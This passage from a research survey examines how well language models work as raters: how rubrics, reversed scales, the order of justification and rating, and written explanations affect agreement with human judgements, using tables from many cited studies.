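The long prompt did change the kind of mistakes the models made. Wrong answers that a model had accepted made up 81.3% of the errors with the basic prompt and 52.4% with the long one. At 96.5% accuracy, a model makes about 21 errors, so this is a change from roughly 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections to 11 and 10.

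Nine of the ten models became stricter with the long prompt. They seem to be responding to its text, which contains a stricter rule to reject a response with one critical error even if the final answer looks plausible.

The scoring makes it hard to tell whether the models applied the rule correctly. A response that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning should fail under the long prompt but could reasonably pass under the basic one. However, the scoring used the same correct verdict for a response under every prompt. This was the verdict that at least 90% of the model and prompt combinations agreed on or, failing that, one decided manually. In some of the ten rejections counted as wrong, the model may therefore have done what its prompt required.

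### Turning the scale around

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether scale points keep their meaning by reversing the numbers. In the ordinary prompt 5 meant excellent, and in the reversed prompt 1 did. The criteria stayed the same. A reversed rating converts back to the ordinary five-point scale with

converted rating = 6 − reversed rating.

A model that goes by the meanings should give a 5 in one version and a 1 in the other, and the two will match after conversion. But models don't always repeat their own ratings even when nothing changes, so Kim and colleagues also ran the ordinary prompt twice. Their measure is

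excess disagreement = agreement between two ordinary runs − agreement between an ordinary run and a converted reversed run.

They tested seven models on five benchmarks. The table gives four of the models on SummEval, the benchmark of machine-written summaries.

| Model | Two ordinary runs agree | Ordinary and reversed agree | Excess disagreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
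| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 show similar disagreement between their ordinary and reversed ratings, but the repeated run shows that the reversal accounts for more of Gemma's. Gemma nearly always gives the same rating when the scale stays the same, so most of its disagreement comes from the reversal, whereas most of GPT-5.4's would have occurred without it.

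Across all models and benchmarks, excess disagreement was above zero in 34 of 35 cases and exactly zero in the other. It occurred even though the models had to write out their reasoning before giving a rating.

GPT-4o mini still mostly followed the reversed scale. If it had kept giving high numbers to good summaries, its ranking of the summarization systems would have flipped after conversion, but the rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.82. The usual meaning of the numbers does appear to have influenced some ratings, though exact agreement doesn't show by how much. Kim and colleagues didn't have people use the reversed scale, and people who are used to 5 being best might make mistakes with it too.

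For six of the seven models, the reversal harmed SummEval ratings of factual consistency least. A model can check factual consistency against the source text, while coherence and relevance leave more to judgement. Most C-STS conditions are closer to factual consistency, since a reader can find the number of people or the color of a dress in the sentences.

Smaller changes can also affect ratings. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) changed the order in which the prompt listed the scores and replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The models' ratings changed even though the scores meant the same thing. The paper recommends listing the scores from highest to lowest or using letters or Roman numerals, which improved accuracy in its tests.

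### Reversing the criterion

A harsher test is to reverse the rubric's criteria. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reverse each clinician-written criterion for 1,000 medical conversations. Another model, Qwen2.5 7B, judged whether the same answer met the original criterion and whether it met the reversed one. Its verdict changed for only 16.8% of answers written by one model and 32.2% of those written by another.

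These figures are very low, but even a perfect judge wouldn't reach 100%. Suppose a criterion requires the correct starting dose of a drug and the reversed one requires an incorrect dose. An answer that mentions no dose fails both, so the verdict should stay the same. Bagaria and colleagues checked the reversed criteria by hand but don't report how often the verdict should have changed. Qwen2.5 7B is also a small model, as is Mistral 7B, which reversed the criteria.

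A companion test avoids part of this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. Mistral 7B wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. Qwen2.5 7B gave the expected verdicts on both answers in only 37.7% of 493 cases. Some of the answers may not have done what was intended, but it is unlikely that most failed. This small model's verdicts, at least, were a poor guide to whether an answer met the criterion.

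Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the model's verdicts from the criterion without the answer, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion.

### Two explanations for a weak effect

A full rubric adds only 0.001 to GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human raters. The model's default standard may already have matched theirs, or the model may have made little use of the rubric and applied its default standard anyway. On a familiar criterion, both explanations predict the same ratings.

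The rating a rubric calls for can differ from the one a model would give by habit when the rubric asks for something unusual. In the C-STS pair with the condition "number of people", one sentence has two people and the other has three. A model might habitually give a 1 whenever the numbers differ.

| Rule in the prompt | Correct rating | Rating by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers get a 1 | 1 | 1 |
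| Numbers that differ by exactly one get a 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Different numbers get a 5 and equal numbers get a 1 | 5 | 1 |

A researcher can distinguish the two explanations only by using the rows below the top one, because nobody would arrive at those ratings without using the rule. Testing more items from the top row would not help.

A proper experiment would also include items whose rating shouldn't change, such as pairs about the color of a dress. Otherwise, a model that becomes erratic under an odd rule might seem to be following it. Each prompt should be run at least twice, as in Kim and colleagues' test, to measure how much ratings vary when the prompt stays the same. People should also rate a sample under the altered rule, since a rule that confuses them is a poor test of a model. Asking the model separately how many people each sentence mentions would help distinguish a misapplied rule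 from a misread sentence.

The evidence suggests that both explanations are partly right. Definitions help most when a criterion's name is uninformative, as with the story criteria and "non-hallucination", which would be unlikely if models ignored the definitions. But contradictions lowered fluency ratings even when the prompt defined fluency clearly, and reversing the scales had some effect on the ratings in nearly every case. It seems that the stronger models usually follow an explicit rule but that prior associations still affect some of their ratings, and how many varies greatly by model.

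The counting rule in the C-STS re-rating offers a simple way to check whether the models applied the rubric. Someone with the separate ratings from GPT-4o and Claude could select the items with explicit but different numbers, confirm the counts by hand, and see how often each model gave the required 1. The published averages can't be used for this because they include the old human rating. A second run without the rule would show how many of those 1s the models would have given anyway.

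## Does asking for a justification improve the rating?

Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for having GPT-4o and Claude justify every C-STS rating. The justifications in the worked examples should help the models understand the rubric, and writing their own should keep them from hallucinating. The second reason depends on whether a model writes its justification before or after its rating.

### Why the order matters

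A language model writes from left to right, and each piece of text depends only on what comes before it. Let x be the whole prompt, r the rating and j the justification. If the rating comes first, the probability of an output is

P(r, j | x) = P(r | x) × P(j | r, x).

The model writes the rating before the justification, so the justification can't affect the rating. If a model gives a pair of sentences a 1 for "number of people" and then writes that each sentence mentions two people, the rating stays at 1 even though the justification contradicts it. Cutting off the output after the rating would leave the ratings unchanged.

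If the justification comes first, the formula becomes

P(j, r | x) = P(j | x) × P(r | j, x),

and the rating now depends on the justification. A model that has just written "two people in the first sentence, three in the second" can use those counts when it picks a number. It can also be misled by them if it has miscounted.

The C-STS prompt asks for the rating first, so the model can't use its justification to check the rating before giving it. The request for a justification could still improve the rating, because it is part of the model's input. So could the prompt's five worked examples, whose human-written reasons show how to apply the rubric. In one, two sentences get a 2 for the location of trash because the second doesn't clearly put any trash outside the trashcan.

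A model that reasons through the sentences before starting its visible answer may already have its reasons when it writes the rating, in which case it matters much less whether the rating or the justification comes first. GPT-4o doesn't do this hidden reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can, but the feature is optional and Zhang and colleagues don't mention using it.

### The missing run on C-STS

Zhang and colleagues report no run without justifications. The nearest thing to a comparison is a test by Tu and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate sentence pairs with a very short prompt. The prompt asked how similar the sentences were with respect to the condition, on a scale from 1 to 5, and told the model to reply only with a score. It included no rubric or worked example. GPT-4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 64.2 with the human re-ratings, compared with 62 for GPT-4o and 66 for Claude under Zhang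 and colleagues' much longer prompt.

These figures show no sign of a large benefit from the longer prompt, but they are weak evidence. GPT-4o may be worse at this task than GPT-4, which would hide a gain from the prompt. Each team also drew its own random 30% of the re-rated items. With about 800 items, a correlation of 64 has a margin of error of four or five points, so all three scores are compatible with no difference. Even a clear difference couldn't be attributed to the justifications, because the rubric, the counting rule and the examples also changed.

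A proper test would keep the rubric, the rule and the sentence pairs fixed. It would vary whether the worked examples include reasons, and whether the model writes its own reason before the rating, after it or not at all. With 800 items and two models, these six prompts would require 9,600 ratings, about a third of the 28,352 that the full re-rating needed.

### Answering a question before rating

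Tu and colleagues tested having the model write answers to questions before it rates. They reused the first step of their error finder, in which a model answers a question about the condition for each sentence. They then gave the model a new prompt containing the two answers and the condition, without the sentences, and asked only for a score.

| Spearman correlation with human re-ratings | Rating the sentences | Rating the answers |
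|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1 | 66.1 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 64.4 |

GPT-3.5 went from almost useless to slightly better than GPT-4. It could evidently find the relevant detail in a sentence when asked for it, but it couldn't find two details and compare them in a single step. Most of the gain comes from the answers. When Tu and colleagues compared the answers' embeddings, without a language model rating them, the similarities had a correlation of 55.4 with the re-ratings.

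GPT-4 gained almost nothing, and its Pearson correlation fell from 63.3 to 60.2. Presumably it could already find and compare the details without writing them down. But the test may also have put it at a disadvantage, because the answers seem to have come from GPT-3.5 in both rows. Tu and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5's answers after two annotators checked a sample of 200 items and gave the top mark to 75% of its answers, compared with 69.5% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 was more reluctant to infer. For example, when asked the age of a swaddled baby, it answered "Not specified", while GPT-3.5 answered "Infant".

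One weakness of the method is that the model can't go back to the sentences. If the answer about plates is "two small pieces of cake", the model has to base its rating on the cake. Training on bad answers can also work less well than training on the sentences themselves. Tu and colleagues trained a small similarity model on answers written by several versions of Flan-T5, an open language model. It scored 49.6 when trained on the sentences, 43.7 with answers from the smallest version of Flan-T5, and 62.3 with answers from a version about 35 times larger.

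These answers aren't quite justifications, because each states a fact about one sentence and doesn't argue for a rating. Tu and colleagues didn't have the model write a justification before rating the original sentences, so the size of that effect on C-STS is unknown.

### The effect of the request alone

An early experiment suggests that asking for a justification can help even when it comes too late to change the rating. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had GPT-3.5 rate the summaries in SummEval and the chatbot replies in Topical-Chat. They varied what the prompt asked the model to output, sampled 20 outputs for each item and averaged the ratings. The table shows the Pearson correlation with human ratings, averaged over the four qualities rated in each dataset.

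| What the prompt asks for | SummEval | Topical-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| A number only | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| An answer in any form | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| A rating, then an explanation | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| An analysis, then a rating | 0.52 | 0.60 |

(Chiang and Lee also report Kendall correlations, but for Topical-Chat those in the last two rows are identical on all four qualities, which looks like a copying error.)

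Asking the model to give a rating and then explain it raised the correlation with human ratings by 0.15 on SummEval and 0.10 on Topical-Chat. Chiang and Lee point out that the explanation can't have caused this, because it comes after the rating. They suggest that a model that expects to explain its rating chooses one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings tend to be closer to human ones.

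The row for free-form answers makes that account less convincing. The free-form prompt asked an ordinary question, such as how coherent the summary was, and didn't request an explanation. GPT-3.5 mostly replied with a bare number, as it did when told to give only a number. Yet its ratings improved over those from the score-only prompt. The gain was more than half as large as with an explanation on SummEval, and just as large on Topical-Chat. So a good part of the apparent benefit of explaining comes from dropping the "score only" wording, which seems to have been a poor prompt. Compared with the free-form prompt, asking for an explanation after the rating adds 0.06 on SummEval and nothing on Topical-Chat. Asking for an analysis before the rating adds 0.09 and 0.06, respectively.

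Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between explaining before the rating and explaining after it, but *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) reports that writing the analysis first gave better results on 85% of its evaluation metrics. When the rating came first, it didn't always fit the reasons that followed. The paper attributes the improvement to the closer match between reasons and ratings, but a model that has just written an analysis is likely to give a rating that matches it, even if the analysis is wrong.

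### A change in the level of the ratings

The order of the rating and the justification can also move all the ratings up or down. Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, asked GPT models to score 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for problems such as repetition and contradiction, from 1 (no problems) to 10 (severe problems). Each model scored every set ten times under each prompt.

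| Mean score | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

For the June version of GPT-4, asking for reasons after the score made hardly any difference, but asking for them first raised the mean by two points. The reasons were similar in both orders. Apparently the model could describe the problems either way, but its score fully reflected them only when it described them first. For the November version, asking for reasons made a difference, but it barely mattered whether they came before or after the score.

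Higher scores may well be more accurate here, because Chen and colleagues had picked dialogues with known problems. But they didn't collect human ratings, so their results can't show which order is better. The results do show that a researcher who changes the order halfway through a re-rating could shift the new labels by a fifth of the scale, and Spearman correlation might not reveal the shift.

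The prompt contained five special rules, for example that the number of problems should count for more than their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed these rules in a closer study of one set of dialogues, the differences between the prompts shrank. Writing the reasons first may therefore help a model apply rules it wouldn't follow by default. One set of dialogues is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, the C-STS prompt combines an unusual counting rule with the less helpful order.

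### How an explanation narrows the scores

So far, explaining first looks harmless at worst. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found a cost. Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every possible number. The usual procedure keeps only the most likely one. An alternative is to take the average,

mean rating = Σ k × P(k),

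where k runs over the points of the scale.

Suppose a model gives one answer a 60% probability of a 6 and a 40% probability of a 7, and gives another answer 90% and 10%. The most likely rating is 6 for both, so the answers tie. Their average ratings are 6.4 and 6.1, which puts the first answer slightly ahead. If the model writes an explanation before each rating, the explanation will probably support a 6 both times, and the model will then put nearly all the probability on 6. This makes the averages almost equal, and the preference for the first answer disappears.

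Wang and colleagues tested whether asking for a justification improves the rating, using pairs of chatbot answers in which human annotators had identified the better one. The models rated each answer separately from 1 to 9. A pair counted as correct if the model rated the better answer higher, and as half correct if the ratings tied. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 such pairs.

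| Accuracy (%) | Most likely rating, explained first | Most likely rating, no explanation | Average rating, explained first | Average rating, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

The three small models did better without an explanation, especially when Wang and colleagues used the average rating. Asking GPT-4o for an explanation made little difference to how well it did, but reduced the standard deviation of its probabilities from about 0.8 points to 0.3.

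Some of this loss comes from using a single explanation. The total variance of the ratings has two parts:

variance = average variance within an explanation + variance between explanations.

When a model writes one explanation, we see only how its ratings vary given that explanation. Sampling many explanations and averaging the ratings would also capture the variation between explanations, but would take many times the compute. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but Chiang and Lee averaged 20 outputs per item, which may be partly why explanations helped in their experiment. In the C-STS procedure, each model gave one whole-number rating per item, with no averaging. This is closest to the "most likely rating" columns, where GPT-4o did about one point better with an explanation.

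In the same study, small models did worse on one task without an explanation. When the prompt showed both answers and asked only which was better, removing the explanation cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.9% to 58.9%, and that of Prometheus 2 from 59.6% to 48.2%, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4o's accuracy rose slightly, from 88.4% to 89.7%. C-STS is somewhat similar to this task, since the model must compare two texts and give the result as a single number. That may be why GPT-3.5 gained so much from Tu and colleagues' questions.

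### Thirteen models with and without an explanation

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest comparison. It had 13 models compare answers to 650 questions, with six answers to each question. Every pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and a model contradicted itself if it preferred the first answer both times. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the "easy" set and from a single model in the "hard" set, so the hard set's answers were much closer in quality.

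The main prompt called for an explanation before the verdict, and a second version called for the verdict alone. The table gives, for each of six models, the share of pairs on which the model contradicted itself.

| Inconsistent pairs (%) | Easy, explained | Easy, verdict only | Hard, explained | Hard, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2 | 8.2 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3 | 15.2 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
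| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 46.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4 | 15.2 | 50.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 36.4 | 57.3 | 62.5 |

On the easy set, 10 of the 13 models were less consistent without an explanation, though often by only a point or so. On the hard set, 7 of the 13 were less consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker models need the explanation, while some of the best do as well or better without it. The large losses were indeed among weaker models, such as Qwen3 30B. But ability is at best a rough guide to which models benefit, since GPT-4o mini was among the least consistent models on the hard set and improved by 8.5 points without an explanation.

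Some models still reason in the "verdict only" condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers regardless of the prompt, so the second prompt removed only the visible explanation and, unsurprisingly, its results hardly changed. Feng and colleagues also directly varied the amount of hidden reasoning in another model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that more reasoning made the verdicts somewhat more consistent.

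A model can be consistent without agreeing with people. For example, a model that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself. Across the 13 models, inconsistency scores correlated strongly with error rates against known answers (Spearman 0.89), so more consistent models tend to be more accurate. But a prompt that makes one model more consistent may not make it more accurate.

Writing general criteria before the verdicts had a clearer benefit. Feng and colleagues had a model write criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. A model that explains each pair separately can use different standards each time, and fixed criteria prevent that. In re-rating, a rubric with special rules already fixes many of the criteria.

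### Ratings without any written answer

*BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing whether a model must write to judge well, by deriving ratings from the model before it wrote anything. The researchers used 700 chatbot conversations that experts had rated from 1 to 5 for user satisfaction. They ran each conversation through the model with a positive prompt and again with a negative one, recorded the model's internal activations at the last word each time, and took the difference. A simple regression converted that difference into a rating.

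Ratings obtained from Qwen3-14B without a written judgement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 against the experts. The same model reached 0.62 when it wrote its judgement out, and the larger Qwen3-Max reached 0.73. So most of the information needed for a good rating was already in the model before it produced any text.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the regression learned from the experts' own ratings and the models that wrote their judgements didn't. The regression's result also depended heavily on a training step that gave more weight to unusual conversations. Without it, the alpha fell to 0.62, no better than the written judgements. On the coherence of answers in another dataset, a model trained to write critiques did better, reaching 0.52 compared with 0.47 for Sun and colleagues' method with the same base model. Sun and colleagues think coherence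 requires explicit step-by-step reasoning, and expect the same of tasks such as finding bugs in code.

### Which ratings benefit

The most convincing gains are for weaker models on multi-step tasks. GPT-3.5 needed to extract a detail from each sentence before comparing them, and small models needed an explanation to choose between two answers. Strong models gain much less, and two results leave little room for a justification to help. On plain sentence similarity in STS-B, ratings without explanations already reached an ICC of 0.905 between models and students. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of newer models, less hidden reasoning barely affected accuracy when the correct answer was in the prompt.

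Within C-STS, the benefit of asking for a justification probably depends on the condition. Comparing the colors of two dresses takes little reasoning. For "number of people", the model has to count the people in each sentence, compare the counts and then apply a rule that overrides the general rubric. Writing out the counts before the rating therefore seems most likely to help on these items. An improvement on those items alone could barely change the correlation over the whole dataset.

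Putting the justification before the rating would take little work, because GPT-4o and Claude already write both for every item. Only the order in the prompt and its five examples would need to change. A test of this should compare the average rating before and after the change, as well as the correlation, because the same swap moved GPT-4's scores by two points in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

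## Can a written justification expose a wrong rating?

A justification written after the rating can't change it, but it can help someone notice that the rating is wrong. For example, a model might give a pair of sentences a 5 for "number of people" and explain that both mention three people. If one mentions only two, a reader who checks that sentence will catch the mistake. Zhang and colleagues don't describe any person or model reviewing the justifications that GPT-4o and Claude wrote, and their manual check covered only the conditions and the ratings.

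### What a reader needs

A written justification can expose a wrong rating only if it states the detail that the rating relies on, the reader can check that detail against the text, and the detail is relevant to the scale point chosen.

The case of the cake and the plates meets all three, but an automatic check still missed the error. Tu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for the amount of plates in a sentence about cake on a white plate, and it answered "Two small pieces of cake". The answer is explicit, the sentence is short, and under the counting rule the number of plates determines whether the rating is 1 or 5. But their error finder compared the two answers only with each other, not with the sentences, so it could not detect the mistake.

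A reader who checks the sentence can also miss the mistake, because the sentence does mention a couple of small pieces of cake. GPT-3.5 counted the wrong thing but made nothing up. The table gives three invented justifications for rating this pair 1, when it should get a 5.

| Invented justification for a 1 | True of the sentences? | What gives the mistake away |
|---|---|---|
| The first sentence has two plates and the second has one. | No | The first sentence mentions one plate |
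| The first sentence has two pieces of cake and the second has one plate. | Yes | It compares cake with plates |
| The number of plates is different. | No | Nothing, until the reader counts the plates in both sentences |

The middle justification would pass a check for truth alone. The last one is false, but it doesn't help the reader, because finding the error takes as much work as rating the pair from scratch.

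One of the worked examples in the C-STS prompt fails the third condition. One sentence describes toilet tissue on the floor of a bathroom stall, and the other a full trashcan beside a toilet. The rating for "location of trash" is 2, with the justification that the second sentence doesn't clearly put any trash outside the trashcan. This justification is true and easy to check, but it would support a 1 or a 3 about as well. A floor and a trashcan are different places, which could justify a 1, and the rubric gives a 3 when important information is missing.

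The justifications for the examples rated 3 and 4 are similar. In one, a sentence doesn't clarify whether a bay is within a lake, and in the other, a sentence doesn't specify the type of computer. The three ratings differ because the missing information matters more in some pairs than in others, but none of the justifications explains how much it matters. A model that imitates these examples will write justifications that can reveal a misread sentence but will seldom reveal a rating that is off by one point.

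People's explanations have the same weakness. In *VariErr NLI*, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of texts by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote explanations for their labels. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them.

All four annotators rejected an explanation that invented a detail, but they split over one that cited a correct detail that didn't support the label. In the first case, one text is about the Jesuits making little effort to convert people in Asia. An annotator had explained a label by writing that both texts suggest the speaker does not understand. Neither text does, and even the annotator who wrote the explanation rejected it. In the second case, the first text puts the price of a newspaper insert at "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second puts it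 at up to $5. An annotator called this a contradiction because the text gives 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The figure is right, but a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. The annotator who wrote this explanation and one other rejected it, and the remaining two accepted it.

The gap can be much larger when ratings are on a scale. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reproduces comments on a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. One examiner gave it 1.0 because of the omission. Claude 4.6 Opus noted the same omission but considered the reasoning acceptable and gave it 5.5. A second examiner said the section was implied but not named, and gave it 7.0. Checking whether the answer cites the section would not show that any of the three scores is wrong.

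### Do false reasons come with wrong answers?

The most direct evidence comes from Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*. In one task, which was artificial, the model read a list of facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and had to say who hangs out with a student. It answered first and then explained its answer, and a program checked the explanation against the list. The other task asked questions about several paragraphs, some of which were added to mislead the model, and the researchers checked those explanations by hand. Each task had 250 questions. The shares in the table are calculated from the percentages they published.

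| Task and model | Wrong answers with a false explanation | Correct answers with a false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, GPT-3 | 77% | 21% |
| Artificial, InstructGPT | 92% | 12% |
| Artificial, text-davinci-002 | about 84% | about 2% |
| Misleading paragraphs, InstructGPT | 59% | 7% |

In every row, false explanations were far more common with wrong answers than with right ones. To correct answers automatically, the program moved on to InstructGPT's next most likely answer whenever an explanation was false, trying up to five. This raised accuracy on the artificial task from 52.4% to 74.8%. The program could check explanations perfectly, though, because every true one repeated two of the listed facts exactly.

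The design of the artificial task probably explains much of its high detection rate. InstructGPT's explanation supported its own answer 95% of the time, and the true facts supported only one answer, so a model that answers wrongly and then defends its answer must nearly always misstate a fact. When InstructGPT explained first, it could list true but irrelevant facts before answering wrongly, and only about 42% of its wrong answers came with a false explanation. The rating-first order in the C-STS prompt may therefore make some mistakes easier to spot, even though it prevents the justification from improving the rating.

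This should also hold for C-STS items with explicit counts, because the counting rule allows only one correct rating. It is less likely to hold for conditions such as the location of trash, where a model can defend a wrong rating without misstating anything.

Ye and Durrett's third task is closer to C-STS, since the model had to decide whether one short sentence follows from another. InstructGPT's explanations supported its answers 98.8% of the time, but only 62% of the answers were right. Checking that a justification fits its rating is therefore almost useless for finding errors on a task like this. Ye and Durrett didn't judge whether these explanations were true, because many depended on general knowledge. One explanation in the dataset was that a woman in a wheelchair who is following a toddler "may not be his grandmother", which nobody can verify from the sentence.

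As a rough substitute, they measured how many of the explanation's words also appeared in the first sentence. Combining this with the model's own probabilities gave an accuracy of 68.5%, compared with 65.4% for the probabilities alone. All of these models are from 2022 or earlier. Newer models misstate facts less often, so there would be fewer false explanations to find, but the results for text-davinci-002 suggest that the remaining false explanations are still a good sign of error.

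### Reasons written to fit the rating

A justification is *faithful* if it reports what actually led to the rating. Readers usually can't tell whether it does, but researchers can change something that shouldn't matter and check whether the justification changes too.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had language models compare two summaries of the same text, one by a language model and one by an older program that extracts sentences. The models saw the same summaries with no labels, with correct labels for who had written them, with those labels swapped, or with a meaningless official-looking badge. The labels and badges substantially changed both the verdicts and the explanations. For cases where the swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, the researchers also measured whether the wording of the explanation had moved toward the label. Some of that movement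 might be harmless, since an explanation that merely repeats a label would also move toward it.

Their remedy is to have the model write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source text, before it states any preference. The notes are then fixed, and the model must base its scores on them alone. This made both verdicts and explanations considerably more stable. The equivalent for C-STS would be to have the model quote the relevant words from each sentence before rating. But a stable explanation can still be wrong, since a model that mistook pieces of cake for plates every time would pass a test of stability.

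An unfaithful justification, one that doesn't reflect how the model reached its rating, can still expose an error, because a false statement in it is a warning sign. But a model can write a plausible justification for almost any rating, so plausibility is weak evidence that the rating is right. *EVADE* prompted four models to explain each of the three possible labels for the *VariErr NLI* items, and allowed them to decline if a label had no reasonable defense. Three of the models explained all three labels on every item, and the fourth explained an average of 2.87 labels per item. The human annotators had explained an average of 1.76.

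A correct rating doesn't mean the reason given for it is right either. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a model generate reasoning and a rating several times, and kept only the attempts whose rating matched the human one. They consider the reasoning in those attempts more likely to resemble the human rater's, but "not guaranteed" to.

### The same model in a second pass

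The simplest way to check a justification is to have the model that wrote it score it. *EVADE* tested this by having each model score, from 0 to 1, how well its own explanations supported their labels. A label counted as an error if the human annotators who had chosen it rejected all of their own explanations for it on a second look. By that definition, 129 of the 878 labels were errors. The table shows how many of those errors were among the 100 labels that each model scored lowest. A random sample of 100 labels would contain about 15 errors.

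| Model | Explanations scored one at a time | Alongside its other explanations | Alongside all four models' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 12 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24 | 26 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26 | 21 | 22 |

The larger models did better than chance, but even in the best result, the annotators had stood by 69 of the 100 suspicious labels, leaving 31 that they had not. An older method, which uses no explanations but tracks how a model learns each item during training, found about 24 such labels.

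The models were more lenient when they saw one explanation at a time, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.85, than when they saw all their explanations for an item together, with averages between 0.50 and 0.73. However, three of the four models found fewer errors when they saw the explanations together.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they judged their own explanations, while the annotators had judged the ones they wrote themselves. If an annotator chose a defensible label for a bad reason and the model found a good reason for it, the model would be right to accept the label, but this would count as a missed error under the human standard.

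*EVADE* also used the models' reviews to remove labels before training small classifiers, which usually raised the classifiers' F1. BERT's F1, for example, rose from 0.584 to between 0.586 and 0.642. But removing the labels that the annotators had identified as errors lowered BERT's F1 to 0.550, so a higher F1 is poor evidence that a method has found real mistakes.

People are also lenient toward their own explanations, though less than one might expect. The *VariErr NLI* annotators upheld 88.6% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other three annotators upheld 82.8%. Of the 153 explanations for the label "neither" that the writer or the other annotators rejected, 92 had passed the writer's own review. The month between rounds probably helped the annotators see their work afresh. A model in a new session has no memory of its earlier answer, but it will tend to misread the same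 sentence in the same way.

### A different model

A second model may not share the first one's mistake, but how much it finds depends heavily on what it is asked. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three models rated 2,800 explanations of why a system had denied a request. They used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate whether the reasons were true, whether acting on them would work, and overall quality. An explanation counted as valid if changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed. The table shows how well each rating separated valid from invalid explanations, measured by ROC AUC (0.5 is chance).

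| Model | Are the reasons true? | Would acting on them work? | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

The models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 for truth, and many probably deserved it. These requests had several grounds for denial, so an explanation could give one real ground, omit the others and still be useless as advice. The low figures in the first column therefore don't show that the models failed to recognize false reasons. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma were very good at spotting useless explanations when the question was about the outcome. Qwen was much worse at this, and its overall quality rating did better than its answer to the specific question.

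The plates example is similar. A second model asked whether the sentence mentions two pieces of cake should answer yes and pass the justification. It would be more useful to ask the model what rating the rubric requires given the details in the justification, and whether those details concern the condition at all. No study has tested this on similarity ratings.

A written justification will be less likely to expose a wrong rating where the link between a reason and a verdict is a matter of expert judgement. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models judged whether selected passages were sufficient to support decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. Their agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, with a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. Thirty documents are too few for a firm figure, but the models also gave inconsistent verdicts on the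 same document, while the expert did not.

### A person

People can read the sentences for themselves, but they may trust a fluent explanation instead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers judged whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims to be deceptive, and half were false. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read ten passages from Wikipedia and explained whether each claim was true, and it was right 78% of the time. Sixteen people saw each kind of help, and each person judged 20 claims.

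| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| The Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
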